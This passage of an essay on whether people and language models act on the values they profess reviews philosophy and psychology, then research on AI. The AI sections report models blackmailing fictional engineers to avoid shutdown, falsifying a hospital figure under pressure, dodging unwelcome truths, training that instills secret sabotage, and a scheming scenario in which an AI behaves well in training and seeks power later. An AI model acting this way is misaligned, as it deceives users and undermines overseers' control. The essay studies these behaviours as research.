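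Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, doubts that Huck disowns his motive. For his 1895 public readings, Twain planned to introduce this episode as showing that "a sound heart is a safer guide than an ill-trained conscience". Holton argues that Huck already half recognizes the pull of friendship as a moral one, and that what he calls his conscience merely scolds him whatever he does. The story has a basis in Twain's life. At ten, Twain saw a man kill an enslaved man for doing something awkwardly. He believed the killer had a right to do it, but it seemed "somehow wrong" to him, though he couldn't have explained why. If Holton is right, Huck is torn between two things he partly endorses, and his case doesn't show that a motive can be a person's own even when he rejects it completely.

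Our reactions to Huck may also reveal more about our own values than about his. In 2014 George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe published experiments in which people judged whether someone's behavior reflected his "true self". Participants were more likely to think it did when they considered the behavior morally good. When liberals and conservatives disagreed about what was good, their judgments of the true self differed too. Whether the behavior came from a belief or a feeling made little difference, which is evidence against the idea that people consistently identify the true self with either reason or emotion.

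Suppose Leo says he wants to quit smoking but keeps smoking. Most people think he would be better off without cigarettes, so they will probably say that the real Leo wants to quit. If he instead said he wanted to stop giving money to beggars but kept giving, the gap between his words and deeds would be much the same, yet many people would now say that the real Leo was the generous one. Such judgments are therefore poor evidence of anyone's goals, and psychologists and spouses are as likely to make this mistake as anyone else. The experiments don't prove that there is no true self, but they do show that observers tend to identify a person's true self with the traits they approve of.

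### No single fact

Eric Schwitzgebel holds that someone can be neither quite a believer nor quite a nonbeliever, and this view extends naturally to goals. Wanting to quit smoking would then be a cluster of tendencies, such as saying so when asked, feeling relieved at the thought of having quit, avoiding the tobacco shop and being annoyed after a lapse. If a smoker has about half of these tendencies, it would be partly true that he wants to quit. Whether he really wants to would have no yes-or-no answer, just as there is none to whether a man with thinning hair is bald.

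Daniel Dennett thought that beliefs and desires are patterns in behavior that we can detect by using them to make predictions. If Leo pats his pockets and walks toward the shop, we can predict what he will buy by assuming that he wants a cigarette. Dennett's 1991 paper "Real Patterns" describes two observers who attribute different beliefs and desires to the same person and both predict that person well, but make different mistakes. Dennett thought there might be no further fact about which of them was right. For example, one of Leo's friends might assume that he wants to smoke and make wrong predictions every January, when he tries to stop, while another assumes that he wants to quit and makes wrong predictions on Friday nights.

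But a third friend could predict Leo's behavior better than either of them by saying that he wants to quit and finds cigarettes hard to resist in bars. Even if two rough descriptions predict equally well, there may still be a fact about what Leo wants, because a more detailed description may predict better than both. Schwitzgebel would add that what Leo feels and thinks in private is also part of wanting to quit, so predicting what he does isn't enough.

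Even a detailed record of behavior can fit more than one goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, discuss a proposal that a creature has a goal to the extent that assuming it pursues that goal predicts its behavior well. In their example, a mouse in a maze that always heads for the cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. If no route leads to cheese, we can't tell from the mouse's route whether it wants cheese at all. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

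That conclusion seems too strong in Leo's case. If he doesn't smoke on a ten-hour flight, that is no evidence that he wants to quit, because he has no choice. A researcher who wanted to know whether he craves nicotine or the company of other smokers could offer him nicotine gum and see whether he still goes outside. Some questions about his goals may have no answer, but many could be answered with a suitable test.

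Leo's wife is wondering whether to hide his cigarettes. She needs to know whether he would thank her tomorrow, but she can decide without knowing who the real Leo is.

### Evidence that can decide a case

Regret is one sign of what a person would choose at a calmer moment. In a 2004 study of smokers in the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia, Geoffrey Fong and colleagues found that about 90 percent agreed that they wouldn't start smoking if they could live their lives over. But expressing regret in a survey requires no sacrifice, and a person can wish he had never started without wanting to stop now. It would be more informative to ask Leo how he feels the morning after he smokes and the morning after he resists. If he regrets smoking and doesn't regret abstaining, his later judgment favors quitting in both cases.

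How a person responds to a lapse is better evidence of his goal than the lapse itself, because the response takes effort. In 2016 Michael Chaiton and colleagues estimated from a study of Canadian smokers that it may take 30 or more attempts to quit successfully. A smoker who makes a twelfth attempt after eleven failures is working to correct his lapses, even though he still smokes.

A yearly success rate of about 9 percent adds up over time. If 8.8 percent of a group of smokers quit each year and none relapsed, about 60 percent would have quit after ten years (1 − 0.912¹⁰). The real figure would be lower, since some people relapse and those who find quitting easiest do it first. But more than half of Americans who have ever smoked have quit, so an observer who judged every smoker's goal by one year's behavior would be wrong about many of them.

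A person can also bind himself in advance with a commitment contract, agreeing to lose money, or access to it, if he doesn't do what he said he would. Present bias explains why anyone would want one, since on Sunday Leo has reason to restrict what he can do on Monday. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin tested such contracts for saving in a randomized trial with a Philippine bank. Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman ran a randomized trial on smoking, also in the Philippines, and Scott Halpern and colleagues ran another with employees of an American pharmacy company and their relatives and friends.

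| Trial | Contract | Accepted | Result among everyone offered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving, Philippines (2006) | Savings locked until a date or amount the client chose, with no extra interest | 28% | After a year, balances had grown by 81 percentage points more than the control group's |
| Smoking, Philippines (2010) | Savings forfeited to charity if a urine test showed nicotine after six months | 11% | 3 percentage points more passed the test than in the control group |
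| Smoking, United States (2015) | $150 deposit, lost if the person didn't quit, plus $650 for quitting | 14% | 10% didn't smoke for six months, compared with 6% who got only the usual help |

The averages greatly understate the gains among people who accepted. If the offer had no effect on those who turned it down, the Philippine contract raised the chance of passing the test by about 27 percentage points among those who signed (3 / 0.11). The same calculation gives about 31 points for the American deposits. These people put money behind their professed goal of quitting, and many then quit, so the goal passes the cost test.

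The smokers signed the contract voluntarily, so even if the fear of losing money, rather than the wish to be a nonsmoker, made them quit, they chose to give themselves that fear. In the Philippines, people who had been offered the contract were still more likely than those who had not to pass surprise tests after a year, when no money was at stake.

Many of the smokers who refused a deposit contract may still have meant it when they said they wanted to quit. In the American trial, 90 percent accepted a similar program that paid them for quitting without asking for a deposit. Some people can't spare the money, and some wrongly expect to manage without help. In the present-bias model, Leo has no reason to pay for a contract if he doesn't foresee on Sunday that he will change his mind on Monday.

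People who do foresee it may fear that they will fail anyway and lose their money, and they could be right. Anett John offered people in the Philippines a savings contract in which they chose their own penalty for missing payments. Average savings rose a great deal, but 55 percent of those who signed broke the contract and paid the penalty. They had sincerely tried to bind themselves but misjudged what it would take. So if Leo voluntarily signs a contract, that is good evidence that he wants to quit, but refusing is only weak evidence that he doesn't.

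## Does reflection unify a person's goals or tell a story about them?

When Leo signs a contract on Sunday to stop smoking, he is trying to make himself act on Monday as he now thinks he should. Some philosophers think reflection gives everyone this kind of control by turning a collection of impulses into one agent with settled aims. Others think it mostly produces a story about a person's life and leaves their drives much as they were.

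### The case for unity

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that people have to unify themselves to act at all. A person can notice a desire and ask whether to act on it. If Leo smokes whenever his craving is strong enough, Korsgaard would say that the craving produced the smoking and that Leo as a whole did nothing. To act as one agent, he needs a principle for choosing which desires to act on, and that principle must cover more than the present moment. If he would drop it whenever a new desire arose, we couldn't distinguish it from his strongest impulse.

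In a 1989 essay, Korsgaard traced this need to the fact that a person has only one body. If the two halves of someone's brain disagreed about where to spend the afternoon, they would have to settle on one place, because the body can't go to both. People with conflicting motives are in the same position, whether or not they have a single self to begin with.

But having one body only forces Ruth to settle today's conflict. She could favor one side at the charity and the other when she sets the rent. Korsgaard would reply that someone who does this has no real principle and is less of an agent. The philosopher David Enoch objected in 2006 that a person could ask why she should care about being an agent in this demanding sense.

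In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described a person as a human life lived according to a plan. A rational plan has to meet some basic rules, such as taking the most effective means to one's aims. Among the plans that do, it is the one the person would choose if she knew all the relevant facts and had thought carefully about the consequences. Nobody knows that much, so Rawls was setting a standard rather than predicting behavior. His plans largely schedule activities so that desires don't interfere with one another. He thought subordinating everything to one dominant end would be irrational, and probably mad.

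Michael Bratman, another American philosopher, has the most realistic account of how plans unify a person, because he begins with people who have little time to think. Once Ruth has decided to spend Saturdays at the food bank, she stops considering other uses for them. Her plans have to be consistent so that she can carry them all out, and she has to fill in the necessary steps in time. She can also have policies about which desires to count as reasons, and might decide to give no weight to her wish for more rent when a tenant is struggling. Bratman thinks such a policy represents where she stands because it connects her actions over the years. His account therefore avoids the endless series of higher-order desires that troubled Frankfurt's.

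Bratman also thinks Leo has a reason to keep to his plan on Monday, when the craving makes smoking look better than quitting. Leo can foresee that he will later be glad if he holds out and sorry if he doesn't, and Bratman thinks this gives him the reason.

There is good evidence that plans affect behavior, since people who decide in advance when and where to act are more likely to follow through. But Ruth's plans for her job, apartment and vacation could fit the same schedule without serving a common purpose.

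### The case for a story

The American psychologist Dan McAdams thinks adults get much of their sense of unity from a life story that connects the past they remember with the future they expect. In 1997 he and his colleagues compared the stories of 40 adults strongly committed to helping younger generations with those of 30 less committed adults. The strongly committed adults were more likely to say they had been fortunate as children, had noticed others' suffering early, and had seen bad events turn out well. The Canadian volunteers who won national awards told similar stories.

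Living a committed life may lead a person to tell such a story, or telling the story may help her stay committed. People also revise their stories. In a study published in 2006, McAdams and colleagues asked students to describe ten key scenes from their lives. Three months later the students repeated only 28 percent of the scenes, and three years later 22 percent, although the emotional tone was more stable. They may have chosen new scenes to illustrate the same project, but a person's account of her turning points seems to depend partly on when she gives it.

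If stories unified people's goals, people with well-organized life stories should also have well-organized goals. *Components and Correlates of Personality Coherence in Action, Agency, and Authorship* (Fournier, Dong and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 446 adults aged 40 to 65. Participants listed five things they were striving for and rated how much each helped the others and served broader values. They also wrote about a high point, a low point and a turning point in their lives, and trained coders scored how clearly the participants set the scene, ordered the events and developed a meaning.

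The correlation between the two kinds of coherence was −.02, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −.11 to .08. The researchers had found much the same among 391 students and thought the two might become correlated by midlife, but they didn't. Both correlated modestly with how consistent people's values, traits and behavior were. A person can write clearly about a life that went in several directions, so the coders' scores may reflect storytelling skill more than the unity the story describes.

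### Acting to fit the story

The philosopher David Velleman takes a position between these two. As Ward explains it, Velleman thinks that an agent is a system with a drive to act in ways that make sense to itself. A man who forgets where he is going while walking up Fifth Avenue will probably stop until he remembers, even though he could keep walking. Velleman takes this as a sign that people want to know what they are doing while they do it. One way to know is to decide what comes next in the story and then do it, which makes the story true. *Living as Storytelling* (2006), a blog post about this view, notes that people sometimes act first and explain it afterward, and counts these cases as failures of agency.

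Velleman's view implies that changing how people describe themselves should change what they do. In 2011 Christopher Bryan and colleagues reported asking some people survey questions about "being a voter" and others about "voting" before a New Jersey election. About 90 percent of the first group voted, compared with 79 percent of the second. Alan Gerber and colleagues found no such effect in a much larger experiment during the 2014 primaries, though Bryan and colleagues dispute their analysis. We therefore can't rely on small changes in wording to change behavior, but a description someone has lived with for twenty years may have more influence than a survey question.

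Even if Velleman is right, the drive to make sense of oneself doesn't favor the projects people are proud of. Leo could make sense of smoking by thinking of himself as a man who always fails to quit, and lighting another cigarette would then be in character. Velleman also thinks people tell many small stories that never become part of one life story.

The British philosopher Galen Strawson, in *Against Narrativity*, argues that not everyone lives by a story and that not everyone should. He distinguishes Diachronic people, who naturally feel that the self they are now existed in the distant past and will exist in the future, from Episodic people, who don't. Strawson says he is Episodic. He can remember falling out of a boat and seeing the water rush up towards him, but has no sense that it happened to the self he is now. He thinks Montaigne, Virginia Woolf and Bob Dylan are probably Episodic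 too.

*Spectator to One's Own Life* objects that Strawson's argument rests on his report of his own experience, and that someone who lived as he describes would lack integrity. Mackenzie and Poltera (2010), in *Narrative Integration, Fragmented Selves, and Autonomy*, draw on Elyn Saks's memoir of her schizophrenia to argue that people need to be able to connect their experiences in order to flourish. But a severe illness may be a poor model for Strawson's ordinary Episodic person, who knows what he did last year. Strawson replies with the example of musicians, whose past practice shapes how they play even if they don't remember practicing. An Episodic person could likewise keep giving to charity, and make up missed donations, without thinking of her life as a story about generosity.

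Nobody knows how many people are Episodic. If many are, the lack of a life story is weak evidence that someone has no project.

### Conflicting strivings

Psychologists have tried to measure unity more directly by asking people whether their aims conflict. In *Conflict among personal strivings* (1988), Robert Emmons and Laura King asked 88 undergraduates in two studies to list 15 things they were typically striving for and rate how much each pair conflicted. One example of a conflict was wanting to keep relationships on an equal footing and also to dominate and manipulate people. The students also kept diaries or reported their moods when the researchers signaled them.

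Students who reported more conflict between their goals tended to have worse moods and more physical complaints. They spent more time thinking about the conflicting goals but were less likely to act on them. A year later, their ratings of conflict had changed little, so thinking about a conflict between goals didn't usually remove it within a year.

In 1995, Kennon Sheldon and Tim Kasser asked people to rate how much each of their strivings helped with their other strivings and with broader life goals. These goals included intrinsic ones, such as personal growth, and extrinsic ones, such as fame. People whose strivings fitted together better, and who pursued them for their own reasons, reported more vitality and better health.

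Sheldon and colleagues then tested whether training could help students with their goals for the semester, in a randomized trial published in 2002. Students whose goals fitted together best at the start reported the most progress, but the training did not significantly affect how much students achieved. Fournier and colleagues suggest that training might work better for people who choose it. It may also be that organized people have organized goals and finish what they start, so improving the goals alone would change little.

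Newer evidence on how conflicts change over a lifetime is mostly indirect. In 2008 Michaela Riediger and Alexandra Freund found that older adults reported fewer everyday conflicts between what they wanted to do and what they felt they should do. But they compared different people of different ages. The older adults may have reflected more or simply had fewer demands on their time.

Gorges and Grund distinguish conflicts over limited resources, such as time and money, from conflicts between aims that are incompatible in themselves. Ruth can probably settle a clash between the food bank and her brother's birthday by planning better, but planning won't let her charge her tenant both the highest rent and one he can easily afford.

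All these studies relied on people to list their own aims. A smoker might list "quit smoking" and "be a good father", which fit together, and leave out his wish for a cigarette. So a list could look unified because it excludes drives the person doesn't endorse. The link between conflict and bad moods is also hard to interpret, since unhappy students may see more conflict among their aims.

### Philosophers and runaway boxcars

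If reflection gave people a stable ranking of what matters, that ranking should be easiest to see among professional philosophers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, found that the order in which philosophers considered moral dilemmas affected their judgments about as much as it affected other people's. For *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects, and gave the philosophers favorable conditions for avoiding such effects.

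Each participant judged two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar. One was to turn a switch that diverts the boxcar onto a track where it kills one person. The other was either to push someone in front of it or to drop someone through a trapdoor. The table shows how many rated the two acts as equally good or bad.

| Participants and cases | Considered the switch first | Considered the switch second |
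|---|---|---|
| Everyone who judged the switch and the push | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone who judged the switch and the trapdoor | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors specializing in ethics, either pair | 26% | 56% |
| Other philosophers, either pair | 42% | 52% |

The ethicists seemed more easily swayed than the other philosophers, but there were only 99 of them and the difference was not statistically significant. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about these dilemmas were no less affected by the order. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked half of all participants to consider arguments on both sides and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, and more of them distinguished between the two acts (61 percent, compared with 46 percent of the others), but the order swayed them just as much.

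Question wording mattered even more. Among philosophers, 79 percent chose a risky response to a disaster when the options gave the number of people who would die, and 32 percent did when the same options gave the number who would be saved. The figures for the other academics were 83 and 43 percent.

People judged the switch more harshly just after condemning the push or the trapdoor, but the order of the cases had much less effect on how they judged the push. They seem to have adjusted the judgment they held less firmly to fit the one they had just made. This is a kind of consistency, but the result depended on which question came first. The effect on general principles is less certain. In a 2012 study, the order of the cases changed the number of philosophers who accepted that killing as a means is worse than killing as a side effect, but this didn't replicate in 2015.

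According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on Daily Nous, later studies have confirmed that the order in which philosophers see cases affects their judgments. But the cases are imaginary, and a wrong answer harms nobody. A philosopher whose judgments about boxcars shift might never waver in her commitment to her children or to vegetarianism.

### Merging, ranking and pruning

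Suppose Ruth reflects on her wish to fight poverty and her wish for a comfortable income. She might come to want money only as a means of helping the poor. Some AI researchers expect a similar process, which they call value systematization, in advanced AI systems. She might instead keep both wishes but put fighting poverty first whenever they conflict. Or she might only give up acts that flatly contradict her professed aim, such as managing evictions, while her other motives determine the rest of what she does.

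Some people merge their motives, as the award-winning volunteers and many of Colby and Damon's exemplars seem to have done. But such people are rare, and years of service may have done more than reflection to unite their motives. The stable conflicts in Emmons and King's study suggest that most people don't merge theirs, at least not quickly.

Those conflicts are weaker evidence about how people rank their goals, because a woman who always puts her family before her career may still feel torn. People's survey answers are often a good guide to how they trade one thing against another, which suggests that they have some rough priorities. Julia Wise ranked hers deliberately when she set aside money for treats. But a settled ranking should not depend on the order or wording of the questions, and the philosophers' judgments depended on both.

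Pruning fits more of the evidence than ranking or merging does. It explains why believers keep specific rules better than general ideals, which are harder to contradict flatly. It also explains how Ruth can turn down the developer and never think about her own tenant. So reflection probably prunes goals in most people, ranks them where the same conflict keeps recurring, and merges them in a few people. No experiment has compared the three directly, so this is an inference from studies designed to test other things.

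Another weakness of pruning, which ranking and merging don't share, is that it acts only on contradictions a person notices. Ruth could reflect for years on "fighting poverty" without noticing that the rent contradicts it.

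## Do language models act on the values they profess?

A language model is a program that a company trains on an enormous collection of writing to predict the next piece of text. The company then trains it to answer people as a helpful assistant, in a stage called post-training. Most such models will answer yes when asked whether honesty matters. For simplicity, we say that a model professes a value if it endorses that value when asked.

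Companies write down the values they want their models to have. Anthropic trains Claude using a document it calls a constitution, but warns that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals". OpenAI has a similar document called the Model Spec.

Researchers test models much as they test people: they ask a model about its general principles, give it concrete choices in a separate conversation, and compare the answers. *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 two questionnaires designed for people. One asks how much considerations such as fairness matter, and the other asks how wrong particular acts are, such as copying a classmate's exam answers. Each model was fairly consistent within each questionnaire, but its judgments of particular acts conflicted with the values it had endorsed.

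Nunes and colleagues called this hypocrisy, but both questionnaires measure opinions rather than behavior. They argued that researchers have only a language model's textual declarations to analyze. That is less true now that companies let models operate software and carry out tasks.

### General principles and particular cases

*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash with 23 general questions, each paired with several concrete cases. It measured how much a model's support for a principle changed from the general question to the concrete cases. If a model favored sacrificing one life to save five in 90 percent of general answers and 50 percent of concrete choices, the deviation would be 0.4. The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini.

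Some of these deviations aren't contradictions. One general question is whether people put looks before money when they choose a partner. In the concrete version, the model plays Peter, who has to choose between a very attractive woman and a richer one. A model could, without contradicting itself, answer that most people care more about looks and then have Peter choose the richer woman. Ajzen and Fishbein's work on attitudes also suggests that answers to general questions predict particular choices poorly, even if the model has stable values.

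Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, matched the question about values more closely to the question about actions. They asked models about 56 values from Schwartz's work in each of 132 settings, such as health in Nigeria, then had them choose between an action that expressed the value and one that rejected it. In the Nigerian case, GPT-4o-mini rejected social power as a value but chose the action that expressed it.

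One study scored how well models' actions matched the values they professed, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o-mini did best with 0.56, and GPT-3.5-turbo did worst with 0.18. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-2-9B and a version of DeepSeek-R1 came in between. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in 1,144 of 7,392 cases, or 15 percent, which is much less often than a reader might infer from a score of 0.56. The score is low because the measure, called an F1 score, ignores cases in which the model endorsed a value in both its statements and its actions. If GPT-4o-mini rejected the value in both in about 740 cases, its score would be 2 × 740 / (2 × 740 + 1,144), or 0.56.

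### Letting the model say "it depends"

The size of the gap also depends on which answers researchers allow. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models, including Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and Claude models. They ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, by how often each model preferred each one to another in the abstract. They also ranked the values by the model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas, and correlated the two rankings.

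When Llama-3.1-405B had to pick a side every time, the correlation was about 0.2. When it could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, and the researchers excluded those answers, the correlation rose to about 0.7. When models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation for many fell to around zero or below, because they picked a side too rarely to produce a reliable ranking.

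Forcing an answer can make professed values and behavior seem to conflict when they don't. Someone who thinks that honesty sometimes matters more than kindness and sometimes less would have to answer arbitrarily if she couldn't say so. But the higher correlation covers only the comparisons in which the model chose one value over the other, and between 48 and 100 percent of the abstract answers were neutral, depending on the model.

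### Making models do what they choose

All these choices were hypothetical, and people often overstate what they would pay when the question is hypothetical. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore made models carry out the tasks they chose. They tested 20 models:

- Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6
- OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, o3, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4
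- Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro
- Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B
- DeepSeek V3 and R1, Mistral Large, Grok 4.1, Qwen3.5 27B, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.7

In one experiment, language models chose between a short task and the same task at twice the length. They generally chose the short version more often when the task was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. Wang and colleagues call this tedium aversion, but it could also be caution, because the tedious tasks had right answers and a longer list gives more chances to make a mistake.

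In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer, and they strongly avoided questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't want to hear. The estimated effect implies that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, since the model avoids an unwelcome truth without saying anything false. A model that professes honesty should be willing to tell people unwelcome facts, so this is better evidence of a gap between professed values and behavior than a mismatch between two questionnaires.

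Requiring a model to do the work makes its choice less hypothetical, but it isn't clear that this makes the choice a sacrifice. A person who chooses the longer list gives up part of her afternoon, while a model only produces more text.

### Do larger models have more coherent preferences?

Preferences are incoherent if they run in a circle, as when someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and checked whether a single ranking could explain the choices. They found that more capable models had more coherent preferences, and concluded that value systems emerge in models without developers explicitly programming them.

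Wang and colleagues found the same trend in choices that models had to carry out. More capable models made fewer circular choices among questions (r = −.67). But some models, mostly weak ones, tended to choose options by their position. Without the most biased models, the correlation was −.60 for questions and only −.25 for work tasks, and the latter could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all 20 models because choosing by position is also incoherent. That is fair, but it means part of the trend is evidence that weak models choose carelessly rather than that strong ones have a value system.

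Other results depend on the method too. Mahajan and colleagues found that more capable models matched their stated values better under only one of the study's three sets of rules. Wang and colleagues report that *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found only moderate coherence.

A coherent ranking may also have little influence outside the questions that produced it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) used a method like Mazeika's to find how seven models rank religions, animal species, countries and policies. The models were DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. Their rankings were highly coherent and on average predicted 94 percent of the choices that the researchers had held back.

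Then the models wrote essays, grant abstracts and other texts for a competition. Each model was told that if its text won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was sometimes high in the model's own ranking and sometimes low. Other models judged the texts without knowing which outcome the sponsor would fund.

| What differed between the two texts | How often judges preferred the first |
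|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51% |
| Instructions urging effort, against none | 77% |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 41% |

The judges could recognize better work, and a harmful outcome made the work worse, but the models' own preferences made no detectable difference. This weakens the claim that a coherent ranking amounts to a set of goals. It doesn't show that the rankings don't affect behavior, because a good assistant should work equally hard for every client. Zhou and Ackerman cite research by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did match their advice about donations. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that preferences estimated from direct questions only partly predicted what models did in games.

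Together, these studies support the claim that capable models answer one kind of question more consistently. They give much less support to the claim that the same preferences carry over to other situations, which the extension test requires.

### Can models explain their choices?

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked whether language models can accurately report what influences their choices, as Nisbett and Wilson had asked about people. They had models choose between two options, such as two drugs that differed in efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and name the feature that mattered most. The models were GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extra reasoning.

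Freedman and Toni used thousands of earlier choices to estimate how much weight each model gave to each feature. Suppose a model's weights are 1.2 for efficacy, 0.9 for safety and 0.4 for adherence. If drug A is one level better on efficacy, two levels better on adherence and one level worse on safety, the total in its favor is 1.2 + 0.8 − 0.9 = 1.1. The model should choose A about 75 percent of the time, mainly because of efficacy. If it chose A but named adherence as its reason, that reason wouldn't match the weights.

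This method predicted 80 percent of new choices, but the feature a model named matched the estimated one only 61 percent of the time. The models weren't answering at random, since they almost never named an irrelevant feature such as the symmetry of the packaging. Some of the mismatches may be errors in the estimates and not in the models' explanations, because predictions based on the estimates were wrong for a fifth of the choices.

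### Acting against its own judgment

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, looked for cases in which a model does what it has judged to be wrong. In one of 248 scenarios, Dana works at a hospital whose average emergency wait is 38 minutes. A wait under 30 would earn a bonus that pays for three jobs, including hers. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, consistently chose the honest figure of 38 when asked what Dana should do. When it was told that it was Dana and had to answer with one letter, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

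The model acted against its own judgment in about one in five of the scenarios that passed a screening, and did so less often when the researcher removed the pressure of a bonus. The model could reason before judging but had to act immediately, so haste may have contributed. But if haste were the only cause, removing the bonus should have made no difference.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also showed the gap, but the tests detected none in Tulu 3, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B. Tulu 3 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started from the same model and differ only in their post-training, so post-training can determine whether a model acts on its judgment.

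In the two models with a gap between professed values and behavior, reasoning about the stakes before acting reduced violations. Valdesolo and DeSteno's results suggested the opposite for people, who seemed to use their reasoning to excuse themselves. But reasoning mostly made OLMo-3 more likely to follow written rules, even when doing so harmed someone who wasn't present.

### Does training on written principles help?

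Reminding a model of its values doesn't reliably make it act on them. When Mahajan and colleagues put a model's own ranking of values into its instructions, its choices often matched the ranking less closely than before. This happened consistently for Claude models.

Training on principles seems to work better. In earlier tests by Anthropic, models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce this behavior, mostly in versions of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent.

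In another experiment, training on examples of a model behaving well in similar situations cut the average rate of blackmail and other misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the model's values and reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Training on conversations in which the model advised users about their own ethical problems worked as well with a small fraction of the data. This is some evidence that values trained only through advice extend to action, because the tests let the model act. But Anthropic was testing its own models, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model may memorize a constitution without internalizing it.

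Training a model on a character from the beginning may help more. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports that two models trained this way, on a character based on a constitution, had value priorities that agreed with the constitution 75 and 65 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 32 percent for other methods. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B on short lists of statements about a character, such as a loving or sarcastic one. This raised the average correlation between the three models' preferences among traits from .44 to .87. The method also worked for a character that secretly sabotages its users, so it can instill bad values too.

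Some gaps between the values models profess and how they act begin in the written principles. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve leading models and found contradictions and ambiguities in companies' documents. When two principles require opposite things, a model can't follow both.

### Why a gap need not mean a hidden drive

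Batson's participants had an obvious motive for ignoring the coin, because the better task earned raffle tickets. When a model endorses honesty and then enters a false figure, there may be no similar motive to find. The endorsement may only be text that the model learned to produce when someone asks about honesty. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, found that different models state nearly identical values, far more alike than people's, but often don't act on them. We would expect this if companies trained their models to give similar answers to questions about values.

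*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that training on a constitution teaches a model which outputs count as compliant, not what the principles mean. If so, a model could learn one response to questions about honesty and another to situations like Dana's, with neither controlling the other. The model would then behave inconsistently without having a concealed goal.

Kutasov and colleagues explain the blackmail in a similar way. They think Claude treated the test as the beginning of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction about AI often does, because its safety training had mostly covered ordinary conversations. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A hidden wish to survive shouldn't depend on the name, but a learned character might. This doesn't rule out hidden goals in models, and a model that continues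 such a story with real tools could still do harm.

Researchers can't assign life projects to people at random, but they can train two copies of a model differently and compare their behavior. For example, they could change only how one copy is trained to discuss honesty, then see whether it became more willing to answer questions with unwelcome answers. If it did, the model's statements about honesty would have some connection to its conduct.

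## What does the human record imply for expecting coherent goals in AI?

Researchers can retrain today's models and watch what changes, but they can't experiment on the far more capable systems that worry them most. Some of them therefore reason from the one familiar case of minds that formed large ambitions:

1. Evolution gave humans drives that helped their ancestors leave descendants.
2. People reflected on what they wanted, and some adopted far-reaching aims, such as ending poverty or spreading a faith.
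3. Those aims steer what these people do.
4. Training gives an AI system a mix of dispositions that earned high scores.
5. A capable enough system may reflect on them, as people did, and adopt a far-reaching aim that its developers never intended.
6. Such an aim would give the system a reason to behave well in training, so that developers release it, and to seek power later.

AI researchers call this last strategy scheming. In *AI Goals Forecast*, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2025) suggests that AI systems might reason about morality and form unexpected goals, the way some people study philosophy and adopt grand ideologies.

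The evidence about people mainly concerns whether the aims they adopt guide their behavior. If those aims rarely do, then by analogy we have reason to expect AI systems to say they have grand aims, but much less reason to expect them to act on those aims. Scheming could still arise in another way, for example if a company deliberately trained a system to pursue a distant goal and got the goal slightly wrong.

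### Clean and messy minds

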